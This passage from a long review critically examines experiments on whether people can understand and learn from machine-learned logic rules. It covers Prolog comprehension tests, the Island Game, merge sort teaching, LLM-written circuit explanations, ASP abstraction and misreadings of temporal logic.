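For example, the clause p(X,Y) ← p1(X,Z), p1(Z,Y) contains three predicate symbols and six variables, counting repeats, so its textual complexity is 9. Renaming p1 as *parent* would leave the count at 9.

Muggleton and colleagues expected comprehensibility to rise with recognition and to fall with inspection time and textual complexity. They also expected that people who took a long time to name a predicate would get the name wrong.

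### A question from the test

The first experiment used four relations: grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor. Teachers of Prolog have long used such examples. The program always called the relation p, and the students had to work out from the clauses what p meant. Here is the grandparent problem in one of its private versions:

p(X,Y) ← p1(X,Z), p1(Z,Y)

p1(X,Y) ← q1(X,Y)

p1(X,Y) ← q2(X,Y)

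The facts include q2(af,aj), q1(aj,ap) and q1(aj,aq). Is p(af,aq) true?

The answer depends on whether something links af to aq in two steps. Here aj does, because q2(af,aj) gives p1(af,aj) and q1(aj,aq) gives p1(aj,aq), so the answer is yes. In the public version, q1 is *father*, q2 is *mother*, and the question is whether p(mary,jo) holds when Mary is Harry's mother and Harry is Jo's father. Most readers will find this version much quicker to answer.

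Each problem had seven questions. Five were of this kind, with "true", "false" and "don't know" as options. The other two asked who could fill a gap, as in p(john,X), and offered four possible answers besides "don't know".

The participants were cognitive science students at the University of Osnabrück who had taken at least one semester of Prolog. Of the 87 who started, three did not finish. The researchers also excluded six who answered "don't know" to more than half of the questions, which left 78. These exclusions are understandable, but they removed some of the people who found the programs hardest to read.

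The experiment varied three things in a 2 × 2 × 2 design. Some students saw public names and others saw private ones. Some had to name p before answering the seven questions and others afterwards. Every student saw two problems with the invented predicate p1 and two without it, in which the clauses listed every combination of father and mother.

The label "public" is slightly misleading for the first of these variations, because it applied to *father*, *mother* and the names of the people but not to p and p1, which kept their private names throughout. No student saw a program in which p1 was called *parent*, so the experiment doesn't show how much a good name for a latent predicate would help. Gentili and colleagues, who had language models supply such names, treat it as obvious that unnamed predicates make programs harder to understand and debug. They are probably right, but this experiment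 didn't test that.

### Naming and scoring

Students who gave p a correct name scored higher on every problem. The table gives mean scores out of 7, with the number of students in brackets.

| Relation | Correct name | Wrong name | No name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 6.68 (28) | 5.15 (46) | 4.75 (4) |
| Grandparent | 6.56 (50) | 5.04 (23) | 3.40 (5) |
| Great-grandparent | 6.76 (54) | 5.78 (18) | 3.00 (6) |
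| Ancestor | 5.75 (32) | 3.08 (39) | 2.86 (7) |

The gap between correct and wrong names was statistically significant for all four relations (p < 0.001), and largest for ancestor. This may be because people understand a private predicate by matching it to a concept they already have, after which the questions are easy. Notes from a pilot study at Imperial College London are consistent with this explanation. About a third of the 16 students wrote on their question sheets, and some wrote names next to p and p1 before answering any questions, though nobody had told them to.

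But students who read clauses well will tend both to find the name and to answer the questions correctly, even if the name doesn't help them. Working through the questions could also reveal the name. The experiment required some students to name p before answering the questions. If finding a name makes the questions easier, these students should have done better, but in general they did not, which surprised the researchers. This result isn't decisive either, because students told to find a name may not find the right one, and students in the other group may have named p in their heads, as some of the Imperial students did on paper.

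A wrong name did not always mean a failure to understand. Some students described grandparent as "parent of parent with 2 children", which adds a detail from this particular family. In the private condition, one answer was that X and Y "are connected via an internode". This is a fair description of the private program, which contains nothing about families.

Faster students also tended to score higher. The correlation between time and score was −0.38, so differences in time account for about 14 per cent of the variation in scores. However, the time was recorded until the student had answered all seven questions, so it included both studying and answering and was not inspection time as defined. Students who named p correctly were also quicker to name it, except on ancestor, although few of these differences were significant. Muggleton and colleagues suggest that a system could use this by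 offering examples of a predicate when a user is slow to name it.

### Public and private names

The comparison between public and private names is better evidence about names than the correlation with naming, because the researchers decided which participants saw which names. Average scores were higher with public names on all four problems, but the difference was significant only for grandfather (an estimated 1.55 points, p = 0.03). The estimated difference for great-grandparent was 1.12 points, just short of significance (p = 0.069).

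This is weaker support than one might expect for such an intuitive idea. With four problems tested, one result at p = 0.03 would not be very surprising even if names made no difference, though the consistent direction of the results is some evidence that they do. The private version also changed two things at once, the people's names and the words *father* and *mother*. A student in the public condition could recognise a family, guess that the predicate p meant "grandparent", and read the answers off the family tree printed beside the program without consulting the clauses again.

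There is also a problem with grandfather itself. As both papers print them, its two versions define different relations. Without p1, the body of one clause is father(X,Z), father(Z,Y) and the body of the other is father(X,Z), mother(Z,Y), so X is the father of one of Y's parents, as intended. With p1, the main clause is

p(X,Y) ← p1(X,Z), father(Z,Y)

and since p1 means "parent", X is now either parent of Y's father. Matilda, whose son John is Harry's father, counts as Harry's "grandfather". Jake, whose daughter Alice is Ted's mother, does not count as Ted's. The two versions disagree about eight pairs of people in the family tree. The body should have been father(X,Z), p1(Z,Y).

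The error may appear only in the printed figure. If the students saw it too, those who read the clause correctly had good reason not to answer "grandfather", which would help to explain why only 28 of 78 named the simplest relation correctly. It might also explain the odd result that the advantage of public names on this problem differed by about two and a half points between the versions with and without p1 (p = 0.017). In that case, the only significant benefit of public names comes from the one problem with faulty material. Either way, a team of specialists in logic programming and cognitive science published a clause with only two conditions twice without noticing the error.

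Expertise probably matters too. In the pilot study, 13 of the 16 Imperial students, who had a strong background in logic and Prolog, answered every question correctly, which left them no room to improve. Schmid and colleagues observe that the students gained nothing from public names or invented predicates, and that novices might show stronger or different effects.

### Shorter programs

Invented predicates make some programs much shorter. The table below gives the number of symbols, counted as the definition prescribes. The last column averages the scores of all 78 students, about half of whom saw each version.

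| Relation | Symbols without p1 | Symbols with p1 | Mean score out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 18 | 21 | 5.7 |
| Grandparent | 36 | 21 | 5.9 |
| Great-grandparent | 96 | 24 | 6.2 |
| Ancestor | 30 | 27 | 4.2 |

If textual complexity governs comprehension, p1 should help most with great-grandparent, where it replaces eight clauses with three and cuts the symbols by three-quarters. It helped there by an estimated 1.59 points, but only among students who had private names and answered the questions before naming p, and the result was not significant (p = 0.09). With 78 students divided among eight combinations of conditions, each such estimate is based on roughly ten people per group. Muggleton and colleagues count the hypothesis as partially confirmed, but "not refuted" would be more accurate, since the other problems showed no consistent benefit.

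Textual complexity does no better as a guide to which relation is hard. Great-grandparent has by far the longest program in the experiment, and students scored highest on it. They scored lowest on ancestor, whose program is short in both versions. With p1, the first clause covers parents:

p(X,Y) ← p1(X,Y)

The second covers more distant ancestors, and here p appears in its own definition:

p(X,Y) ← p1(X,Z), p(Z,Y)

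To show that Jake is an ancestor of Jo, a reader has to apply the second clause to Jake and John, apply it again to John and Harry, and then apply the first clause to Harry and Jo. A symbol count doesn't measure any of this work. The eight clauses for great-grandparent are long but repetitive, so a reader who sees the pattern in the first few can skim the rest.

In *Comprehensibility*, a lecture on these experiments, Muggleton (2024) links them to Philip Johnson-Laird's theory that people understand a sentence by building mental models of the situations it allows, and make mistakes when there are too many to hold in mind. "Both p and q" takes one model, "either p or q but not both" takes two, and "not both p and q" takes three, though the three statements are about equally long. A measure based on the number of models might predict errors better than Sz, but a simple version would not easily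 explain the good scores on great-grandparent, which has eight alternatives.

All these comparisons are uncertain because every student did grandfather first and ancestor last. Practice may have raised the scores on great-grandparent, and boredom may have lowered those on ancestor. Oddly, ancestor was the only relation on which students did best with private names and no invented predicate. Schmid and colleagues planned a follow-up that varied the order of the problems to find out whether this effect was real.

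The test also departed from the definition in a way that may have hidden a benefit of short programs. Students first saw the program on a page of its own, but the next page showed it again with the first question or the request for a name. They therefore didn't have to work "without further sight", and could look at the program instead of remembering it. A program's length should matter most when people have to work from memory. But a chemist using a learned rule would normally have it in view, so the experiment may be more realistic than the definition.

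### An invented chemistry

People already know what a grandparent is, so the first experiment couldn't show that a program had taught them anything. The second experiment tested whether a program could teach. Its participants were 43 cognitive science students who, like the first group, were from Osnabrück and had a good background in Prolog and logic.

The students had to imagine that they worked in a chemical laboratory. They received 21 observations about two reactions, such as q1(ab,ac), which means that reaction q1 turns substance ab into substance ac. They also received ten test results:

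| Exothermic | Not exothermic |
|---|---|
| (ac,an) | (aa,ab) |
| (aa,al) | (ad,ai) |
| (ab,ag) | (ab,aq) |
| (ae,ap) | (aj,ap) |
| (aa,ag) | (an,ac) |

The ILP system Metagol supplied four clauses. Each has the head exothermic(X,Y), and their bodies are

q1(X,Z), q1(Z,Y)

q1(X,Z), q2(Z,Y)

q2(X,Z), q2(Z,Y)

q2(X,Z), q1(Z,Y)

A pair is exothermic if two reactions in a row, of either kind, lead from the first substance to the second. For example, q2 turns ac into ag and q1 turns ag into an, so (ac,an) is exothermic. This is the grandparent relation again, with substances in place of people. The observations are the private version of the family tree.

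The researchers randomly assigned students to two groups. The 22 in the first group saw the observations and test results and had to describe the rule in Prolog or ordinary language. They then answered seven questions like those in the first experiment, saw Metagol's rules, and answered seven more. The 21 in the second group did an unrelated task, then saw the rules and answered the questions once.

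Of the 22 students who had to find the rule, 13 attempted it and one succeeded. One of the others wrote only the last of Metagol's four clauses, which covers two of the five exothermic pairs. Another used two conditions to exclude pairs and defined all the rest as exothermic. This definition covers all five exothermic pairs, but it wrongly includes (ab,aq), which takes three steps, and (an,ac), which runs backwards.

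The mean scores out of 7, leaving out the student who found the rule, were as follows.

| Group | Before seeing the rules | After seeing the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to find the rule first (21 students) | 1.76 | 5.24 |
| Saw the rules at once (21 students) | not tested | 4.33 |

The improvement from 1.76 to 5.24 is statistically significant (p < 0.001). Some of it could come from practice, since the same students took a similar test twice. Comparing the second group's 4.33 with the first group's initial 1.76 avoids this problem, because both were first attempts by randomly assigned students. That difference of 2.57 points is about 3.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Including the successful student, with a score of 7, would raise the first group's initial mean only to 2.0.

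The students who first struggled with the examples scored 0.91 points higher than those who went straight to the rules. The researchers had predicted no difference, and the difference they found was not significant (p = 0.119). But with only 21 students in each group, the results are compatible with anything from a slight disadvantage to a gain of about two points, so it remains unclear whether trying the problem first helps.

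### How large was the benefit?

The students had studied the examples, but their starting score of 1.76 out of 7 was lower than guessing would give. A student who guessed at random, never choosing "don't know", would on average get half of the five true-or-false questions and a quarter of the other two right, for a total of 2.5 + 0.5 = 3. Many students presumably answered "don't know", which scores nothing. Others may have correctly applied a wrong rule. On the family version of the questions, the student who wrote only the last clause would have scored 2 out of 7 by following it exactly.

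The rise from 1.76 to 5.24 therefore reflects both better understanding and a greater willingness to answer. The second group's 4.33 is a real but modest gain over the baseline of 3. Students with a good background in Prolog got 62 per cent of the answers right on a program of four short clauses, and 75 per cent if they had worked on the examples beforehand. Given these scores, Muggleton and colleagues are generous in writing in their abstract that participants could apply the definition "correctly".

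In the grandparent test, the right answer to four of the five true-or-false questions is "true", and the right answer to both remaining questions is the option that lists two people. Someone who ticked "true" throughout and always chose the longest list would have scored 6 out of 7 without reading the program. The questions were not a random sample, but a random sample would have a similar problem. Only 16 of the 272 ordered pairs of different people in the tree are a grandparent and grandchild, so always answering "false" would score about 94 per cent. Accuracy alone would not measure understanding well on either test. A better test would balance true and false cases and choose false ones that catch likely mistakes, such as great-grandparents and reversed pairs.

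### What follows for clauses and neural features

Despite these reservations, the second experiment meets Michie's ultra-strong criterion, since people who saw the learned rules did better than people who had only the data. Ai later described it as the first demonstration of its kind. It also partly answers the objection that ILP researchers had inferred readability from logic alone, because people used machine-learned clauses, with names that meant nothing to them, to answer questions they could not answer from the examples.

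In the lecture, Muggleton concludes more broadly that machines can teach humans unfamiliar concepts. But this concept was unfamiliar only because it was disguised. If the substances had been people and the reactions *father* and *mother*, most of the students would surely have found the rule themselves and learned nothing from Metagol's output. Still, the example shows that a person may fail to recognise a simple structure in unfamiliar data and yet be able to use a statement of it. That could be valuable in real chemistry, where the relations don't have everyday names. But real rules are often longer, and nobody in this experiment was a chemist. Because the domain was invented, subject knowledge could neither help nor interfere, so we can't tell from the results how a domain expert with no training in logic would cope.

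The study provides no evidence that clauses are easier to read than anything else. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* restates the definition as a comparison, in which one model is more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when applying it to new cases. By this standard, the first experiment compared logic programs with one another, and the second compared a logic program with no explanation. No group read a lambda term, a diagram or a description of a neural feature. Nor did any group read the sentence "two reactions in a row lead from the first substance to the second", which might well have been easier to understand than all four clauses.

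An experimenter could extend the method to neural features, but would need a second score. C(S,P) would measure only how well people apply a description of a feature. If the description is inaccurate, they could apply it perfectly and still be wrong about the network. Only a comparison with the feature's actual activations would reveal this error.

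## Later experiments on teaching people with learned rules

The students in the 2018 experiment read clauses in the form Metagol output. Most people in later experiments read English translations instead, often alongside pictures. The later experiments can show whether the content of a learned rule is worth teaching, but they are much weaker evidence about the clauses themselves, because any benefit or harm may come from the translation.

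Ai put the comparison behind Michie's ultra-strong criterion into a formula. Let C be the mean accuracy on new cases of people who have studied only a set of examples E. Let C_ex be the mean accuracy of people who have also studied an explanation based on M(E), the theory that a machine learned from those examples. The explanatory effect is

E_ex = C_ex − C

The theory is beneficial if E_ex is above zero and harmful if it is below.

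### Noughts and crosses in disguise

The researchers first tried ordinary noughts and crosses with undergraduates at Imperial College London, pupils at a German middle school and online workers, but found no consistent effect. Many of the adults already played well, and the pupils couldn't take in so much information. So the researchers disguised the game as the Island Game, in which two players take turns to claim nine territories, three on each of three islands. A player wins by holding a whole island or three pieces of the same resource. The territories correspond to the nine squares of the original game. If the islands are the rows, the five resources are the columns and diagonals, so players no longer see the familiar lines.

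An ILP system called MIPlain learned to win in one, two or three moves by playing. Its background knowledge included the idea of a pair, meaning two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. With an invented predicate unfolded, its rule for winning in two moves is

win_2(A,B) ← move(A,B), number_of_pairs(B,x,2), number_of_pairs(B,o,0)

A and B are positions, so the rule recommends a move that leaves X with exactly two pairs and O with none. On an ordinary board, suppose X holds the top left and bottom right corners, and O holds the centre and the top right. If X takes the bottom left corner, it blocks O's diagonal and gets two pairs, one in the left column and one in the bottom row, and O can block only one of them.

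The rule is safe only for a player who has already checked for an immediate win. Suppose the squares are numbered from 1 to 9, row by row, with X on 1, 2 and 6 and O on 4, 5 and 8. X can win at once by playing 3. A move to 9 also follows the rule, since it gives X two pairs and O none, but square 3 completes both pairs, so O can block them by playing there, and X can then do no better than draw.

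The researchers translated the learned theory into English, adjusting it by hand, and showed participants the English text but never the clause itself. The text came with pictures of game positions that marked good moves in green and bad ones in red.

Ninety online workers answered 15 questions, trained on nine positions, and then answered rotated and flipped versions of the first 15. During training, everyone learned which moves were right, but only one of the two groups received explanations. The main analysis covers the 58 workers whose first scores were close to the average, 29 in each group. After training, the group with explanations was better than the other at winning in two moves (p = 0.028) and no better at winning in one. Its performance at winning in three moves fell (p = 0.005).

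That last result is the evidence for harm. The researchers define harm as a difference between two groups after training, but they describe the fall as a change from the group's own earlier performance, so the p-value may not test harm as they define it. A second sample, of 13 students in Bamberg, was too small to settle the question because the analysis included only two who had learned without explanations.

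### The cognitive window

To account for these results, Ai proposed a "cognitive window" with two limits, one on the size of a theory and one on the work of applying it. A theory P that is too large for a group of people H does harm:

E_ex < 0 if |S| > B(P,H), where B(P,H) = mⁿ · p⁽¹⁺ʲ⁾ⁿ

S is the space of programs a learner would have to search to find the theory, and B is the largest space the group can manage. The system builds clauses from p predicates and m templates, each with at most j conditions. The number of clauses that everyone in the group can take in is n. MIPlain had four templates with at most two conditions each. The researchers count two predicates, move and number_of_pairs, so each extra clause multiplies the space by 4 × 2³ = 32.

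A theory that takes too much work to apply brings no benefit:

E_ex ≤ 0 if Cog(M(E),x) ≥ CogP(x)

Cog is the number of symbols a computer handles when it answers question x with the learned theory. CogP is the same count for a program that uses as few of the given predicates as possible. In both counts, a board counts as ten symbols. Neither condition guarantees that a theory inside the window will be beneficial.

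The rule for winning in two moves passes both tests. MIPlain's version has two clauses, so its space contains 32² = 1,024 programs. The researchers estimated that the online workers could take in two clauses and the students four, which gives limits of 1,024 and about a million programs. The rule for three moves has seven clauses and a space of about 34 billion programs, far above both limits.

On the board with the bottom left corner free, applying the two-move rule takes 72 symbols if the player considers the right move first: 12 for the question, 33 for making the move, 13 for each of the two counts of pairs and 1 for the answer. The rival program can only make moves and recognise wins. It has to check that none of O's four replies wins, which takes 128 symbols, and then find a winning answer to each reply, which takes at least another 212.

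The large numbers make the first condition look more precise than it is. Both sides are 32 raised to a number of clauses, so the condition applies whenever a theory has more clauses than people can take in. The researchers used the same experiment to estimate how many clauses people can take in, by checking how much of the three-move rule participants covered when they described their strategies after the test. Because these estimates were made afterwards from the participants' own answers, they are not a strong prediction of how those participants would perform.

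People's written descriptions of a rule may also underestimate how well they can apply it. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), a trial with visual explanations instead of clauses, asked participants to predict an AI's decisions and then to state its rule. Of those who saw fully correct explanations, 23 correctly predicted at least 80 per cent of the decisions, but only 12 of the 23 could state the rule.

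The cost measure has a different weakness. It assigns 13 symbols to counting a player's pairs, however much looking that takes. In the Island Game, a person has to check three islands and five resources for each player. The training screen reduced this work by highlighting the participant's own pairs in bold.

The learned rule and the rival program are identical for winning in one move, so the second condition correctly predicts no benefit. But the rule is just to make a winning move, which participants already knew to do from the instructions.

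### Merging before sorting

If long rules overwhelm people, it might help to teach the parts first. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* describes a test of this idea with merge sort, which sorts a list by merging short ordered lists into longer ones. To sort 4, 6, 5, 2, 3, 1, it first makes the ordered pairs 4–6, 2–5 and 1–3. It then merges the first two pairs into 2–4–5–6 and finally merges in 1–3. A version of Metagol learned merging as three clauses. With simpler predicate names, they are

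merge(A,B) ← fill_bags(A,C), step(C,B)

step(A,B) ← compare(A,C), step(C,B)

step(A,B) ← compare(A,C), add_rest(C,B)

In words, the rule is to put each list in its own bag, keep comparing a number from each and writing down the smaller until one bag is empty, and then add whatever remains in the other.

Participants worked with pictures of fruit and a balance for comparing weights, and again saw no clauses. The explanations were sentences and pictures about particular pieces of fruit, for example that C goes before B because it weighs less. Some people learned merging before sorting, and others learned sorting first. About half of the people in each order received explanations of merging, and nobody received explanations of sorting. The researchers recruited 124 online workers and analysed the 79 whose scores on a reasoning test were close to the average. These 79 were in four groups of 19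 or 20.

A perfectly sorted list scored 1, and other lists scored according to their rank correlation with the right order. The researchers halved negative correlations and dropped the minus sign, so a list in exactly the reverse order scored 0.5.

The order of lessons had a significant effect on sorting (p = 0.001). The explanations had no significant effect on merging or sorting, and the researchers found no sign that they worked better with one order than the other. The paper's average scores for particular sorting strategies, weighted by how often participants used them, imply roughly these overall scores:

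| | With explanations | Without explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Merging first | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Sorting first | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Teaching merging first therefore raised the score by about 0.09 points. The lower score for explanations in the first row may well be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that they helped.

The researchers attribute the effect of order to a smaller search. Someone who already knows *merge* can define sorting with three clauses and eight predicates, instead of five clauses and six predicates. Their measure, the number of clauses times the logarithm of the number of predicates, falls from 5 ln 6 ≈ 9.0 to 3 ln 8 ≈ 6.2, but this calculation leaves out the three clauses for merging, which people also had to learn.

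A simpler explanation is the timing of the sorting test, which everyone took last. People who learned merging first went straight from sorting practice to the sorting test, while the others had a lesson and a test on merging in between. The researchers acknowledge that they could not fully rule out such effects.

They also argue that explanations helped people adopt better strategies. They compared each participant's sequence of weighings with those of standard algorithms. One of these, quick sort, is an efficient method that splits a list around a chosen item. Among the 20 people who learned merging first, with explanations, 7 used something like quick sort at least once in practice, and 13 did in the test (p = 0.031).

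But practice had four questions and the test had eight, so people had twice as many chances to use quick sort in the test. Someone with a one-in-five chance of using quick sort on each question would have a 59 per cent chance of using it at least once in practice and an 83 per cent chance in the test. The share of answers that resembled quick sort rose only from 17.5 to 23.8 per cent. Oddly, the number of people using merge sort rose from 2 to 9 out of 20 among those who had learned merging first *without* explanations.

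The researchers count the lack of any effect on merging as support for the cognitive window, because the learned rule took no less effort to apply than the simplest alternative. This support is weak because the groups were so small and because explanations that were merely dull would also have had no effect.

### Explanations written by language models

Translating learned rules by hand takes an expert's time for every new subject. In *LLM-Generated Explanations Do Not Suffice for Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) instead had language models translate rules for finding a faulty gate in an electrical circuit.

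In one of their circuits, a battery feeds gates 1 and 2, both of these feed gate 3, and gate 3 feeds gates 4 and 5, which both lead to a light bulb. A gate passes on power only if all of its inputs have power, and exactly one gate is broken, so the bulb is dark. A test supplies power at the output of one gate. If a test at gate 3 lights the bulb, the fault is in gate 1, 2 or 3, and otherwise it is in gate 4 or 5. A test at any other gate separates only that gate from the other four. Testing at gate 3 is therefore best, because it yields 0.97 bits of information on average, compared with 0.72 for any other gate.

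The ILP system Hopper learned to choose such tests in five stages. The first defines the predicate exclusively_powers, which identifies the gates whose entire output passes through a given point. Later stages use this predicate to split the gates into two groups for each test, then choose the test whose smaller group is largest.

Two coding models, Qwen2.5 Coder 14B and StarCoder2 15B, translated the programs into plain English. A reasoning model, either DeepSeek R1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then combined their versions into one explanation. Both reasoning models also served as judges, along with o3-mini, which had written none of the explanations. The judges had expert-written answers for reference and graded each explanation on qualities such as accuracy, helpfulness, depth and level of detail. They rated the model-written explanations higher than the hand-made ones from the Island Game and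 merge sort experiments (p < 0.001).

The grades were not a reliable check on accuracy. One explanation, written by DeepSeek R1 without help from the coding models, recommended counting the gates before and after each test point along a single path to the bulb. On the path through gates 1, 3 and 4, this method makes a test at gate 1 look as good as a test at gate 3, although the test at gate 1 separates only one gate from the rest. Ai and colleagues say the method is wrong, but the three judges gave the explanation 8, 6 and 9.

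For the human trial, the researchers recruited 150 people online and analysed results from 144. Forty studied the examples alone, 62 also received explanations from the language models, and 42 received short explanations by experts. Both groups with explanations also saw highlights on the diagrams, and nobody read the logic programs. Everyone trained on circuits and then took tests on circuits, flowing water and searching a list. In the preregistered analysis, the three groups did not differ significantly on any subject (p = 0.32, 0.85 and 0.41).

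Among the 56 people who had done well on their first question, those given expert explanations did better on circuits than those given no explanation (p = 0.046) or model-written explanations (p = 0.038). The model-written explanations again gave no advantage over the examples alone. The evidence for the benefit of expert explanations is weaker than it looks from these p-values, because the benefit appears only in subgroups that the researchers explored after the main test had found no significant effect.

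Ai and colleagues conclude that such explanations do not suffice for ultra-strong learning because they are written without regard for the limits of human attention, a flaw the judges' criteria did not penalise. The experts explained how to choose a test in under 40 words, essentially telling people to make the smaller group as large as possible. Claude 3.7 Sonnet used over 300 words and introduced a "Test Point Evaluator", a "Circuit Divider", a "Group Size Calculator" and an "Optimal Test Finder".

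The text that DeepSeek R1 wrote for participants about dividing the gates into groups also gets the central relation backwards. The program looks for gates that send all their power *through* the test point, but the text tells people to look for gates that receive all their power *from* it. Suppose power at the output of gate 4 lights the bulb. Gate 4 must then be broken and the other gates must work. Yet no gate receives its power from gate 4, so the text's method would not rule out any of the five.

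The predicate's name may have caused the mistake. The models had seen the program with its names intact, and "exclusively powers" can mean either that a gate powers nothing except C or that nothing except C powers the gate. The automatic documentation of lambda programs made a similar mistake, confusing a function's inputs. The researchers had reviewed the top-ranked explanations by hand before the trial and evidently missed the error. The trial therefore tested explanations that were both long and partly wrong, and its results can't separate the effects of the two faults.

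All of these models are old by late 2026, and far stronger ones exist. *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (2026) describes experiments in which a newer model, Sol, learned readable rules directly from data. Its rules misclassified an average of 20.7 per cent of test cases across seven data sets, or 22.9 per cent when it was told not to use or write a learning algorithm. A model of this kind might well avoid the reversed relation. It is unclear whether people would learn more from its explanations, since the older models' high grades did not predict what people learned.

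### Leaving out detail and grouping it

An explanation can become simpler in more than one way. Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026), in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, compared removing details with grouping them. They used answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which a solver computes the sets of conclusions that fit the rules. One of their examples classifies flowers:

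needsWater ← habitatWater

needsWater ← habitatMud

scent ← spiky, needsWater, headLargerLeaf

Suppose that every flower under consideration has spiky leaves. *Spiky* then makes no difference and can go. Water and mud lead to the same conclusion, so a single condition can replace them:

needsWater ← habitatWaterOrMud

scent ← needsWater, headLargerLeaf

Formally, let m be the simplification, P the program and AS the answer sets, meaning the solver's conclusions. The simplification is acceptable for a set of cases if every case F in the set satisfies

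m(AS(P ∪ F)) = AS(m(P) ∪ m(F))

In other words, simplifying the conclusions gives the same result as reasoning with the simplified rules.

The researchers wrote the rules for this experiment themselves, so it concerns symbolic explanations in general rather than learned ones. Participants read an English account of how the rules applied to a particular flower, mushroom or cactus, not the rules themselves. For example, they read that one cactus grew slowly because it had many arms, few spines and a thick stem, among other traits. For each kind of organism, participants studied two positive examples with explanations and then classified six new cases without explanations.

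Grouping improved accuracy compared with the full explanation (p = 0.009), as did grouping combined with removal (p = 0.016). Removal alone did not significantly improve accuracy. The researchers measured cognitive effort by answer time. People who received the combined version answered faster than those who received the full explanation (p = 0.018) or grouping alone (p = 0.017). Confidence did not differ significantly between the groups.

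*An XAI View on Explainable ASP* (2026), a survey of the field, summarises the result as showing that grouping helps understanding and removal reduces effort. The evidence that removal reduces effort is indirect, because people were significantly faster with removal only when it was combined with grouping. The groups were also small and uneven, with 44 people in the combined group and only 15 in the group with removal alone. The paper gives a total of 99 participants, but its group sizes add up to 97.

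Grouping may have helped because it gave people more of the rule. A reader who is told that a flower needs water because it lives in water learns nothing about mud. The grouped version, "water or mud", includes both ways of meeting the condition. People who received the full explanation could learn about mud only if one of their two examples happened to grow there.

Removing details from a rule carries a risk that the experiment could not detect. Under the simplified rule, any flower that needs water and has a head larger than its leaves has a scent, while the original rule also requires spiky leaves. Saribatur and colleagues used all the cases in the experiment to work out which details were irrelevant, so no test question could expose the difference. A chemist who applied a shortened rule to new compounds could encounter cases where it disagrees with the original.

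### Smaller trials

Two other recent trials also used explanations in words. *Explainable Benchmarking through the Lense of Concept Learning* (2025) describes a system that learns logical descriptions of the questions a question-answering program can handle. ChatGPT put the descriptions into English, and 41 people used them to judge whether the program would answer particular questions. The majority was right on 16 of the 20 questions, clearly better than guessing. Some of the errors came from the translation. The original name of one relation, "manifestation of", would have served readers better than ChatGPT's paraphrase, "something that has a type or form", which led them to overlook the relation in the data.

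In *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026), 12 people said whether two program-generated explanations made sense. Three-quarters said yes for each, and most of the others said they had needed to reread it. Such opinions can differ considerably from how well people perform, as the experiment with Python lambdas showed.

*AutoSpec* (2026) uses ILP to improve safety rules for AI agents. In its user study, ten people with more than a year's experience of machine-learning systems compared these rules with a language model's explanations of its own decisions. With the rules, they could identify the predicate that had triggered a rule and work out what would have changed the outcome. The language model's explanations were fluent, but participants were unsure where it drew the line between safe and unsafe. This is direct evidence in favour of symbolic rules, but it comes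 from only ten people, all with machine-learning experience. A physician or chemist might find the same rules much harder to follow.

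## How well people read temporal logic and if-then rules

Researchers outside ILP also describe their explicit rules as readable, and some have tested this on people. Unlike a relational clause, an if-then rule such as "if the odour is foul, then the mushroom is poisonous" lists properties of a single object. It has no variables, so readers don't have to track which conditions apply to the same object. A formula of temporal logic describes a sequence of moments, specifying what must be true at every moment, at some moment, or until something else happens.

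Temporal formulas and clauses can both distinguish two properties that occur together from two that may occur separately. For a panel of coloured lights, "eventually red, and eventually green" is true even if the two lights come on at different moments, whereas the brackets in "eventually (red and green)" require both to be on at once. Clauses similarly distinguish a train with a short car and a closed car from a train with a short closed car, by using either different letters or the same letter for the car with each property.

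### An "always" that isn't there

Engineers use linear temporal logic (LTL) to state what software and robots must do. Its main operators are *always*, *eventually*, *next* (at the next moment) and *until*. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) became interested in how people read LTL when they attended a colloquium on robot planning, where neither the speaker nor the audience noticed a mistake in the speaker's introduction to the logic.

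The main tests involved 57 students on a logic course, 29 researchers who had encountered LTL before, and 11 students from a later year who reasoned aloud. They translated formulas into English and English into formulas, and judged whether sequences satisfied a formula. The table gives the percentage of wrong translations.

| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students reasoning aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
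| Formula into English | 23 | 15 | 24 |
| English into formula | 47 | 28 | 47 |

People were much better at reading formulas than at writing them. A domain expert mostly has to read them, but an expert who wants to correct a rule, as the pathologist did with PEIRS, must also write.

One formula that people misread is

red → next (next (next red))

The arrow here means "if the left side is true, then so is the right". A formula with no *always* in front of it is evaluated only at the first moment, so this one means that if the red light is on at moment 1, it is on again at moment 4. A common misreading is that whenever the light is on, it is on again three moments later. Suppose the light is on at moments 1, 2 and 4 and off at all others. The formula is true because the light is on at moments 1 and 4, but the misreading is false because the light is on at moment 2 and off at moment 5. If the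 light is off at moment 1, the formula is true whatever happens afterwards.

Eight of the 57 students added an *always* to this formula, as did four of the 11 who reasoned aloud and four of the researchers. Each researcher translated three of the five formulas, chosen at random, so about 17 would have seen this one. Nearly a quarter of those made this mistake.

Clauses may have an advantage here because they work the way these readers expected the LTL formula to work. The clause p(X) ← has_car(X,Y), short(Y) applies to every train without any word for "every".

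The word *until* caused even more trouble. In LTL, "red until blue" requires the blue light to come on at some point. About half of the 57 students, and nine of the 11 who reasoned aloud, wrongly accepted a sequence in which it never came on. Two researchers made the same mistake. Others believed the red light had to go off when the blue one came on, which LTL doesn't require.

Some errors closely resemble the one about short closed cars. Asked for a formula that makes the red light come on at exactly one moment, four students produced a version of this:

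((not red) until red) and eventually (red → next (always (not red)))

Greenman and colleagues explain that the two halves can refer to different red moments, and suggest that a future language might let people label a moment and refer back to it. Clauses already work this way, since the letter Y can refer to the same car in more than one condition.

Their explanation seems to misread the formula, even though they specialize in misreadings of LTL. They write that the second half requires the light to stay off after some red moment. But an "if … then" condition is true whenever its "if" part is false, so any moment when the light is off satisfies the second half. A light that flashes on and off forever therefore satisfies the whole formula. The explanation would be correct if the formula had "and" in place of its first arrow, so the mismatch may be a copying error.

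### Judging every plan a formula allows

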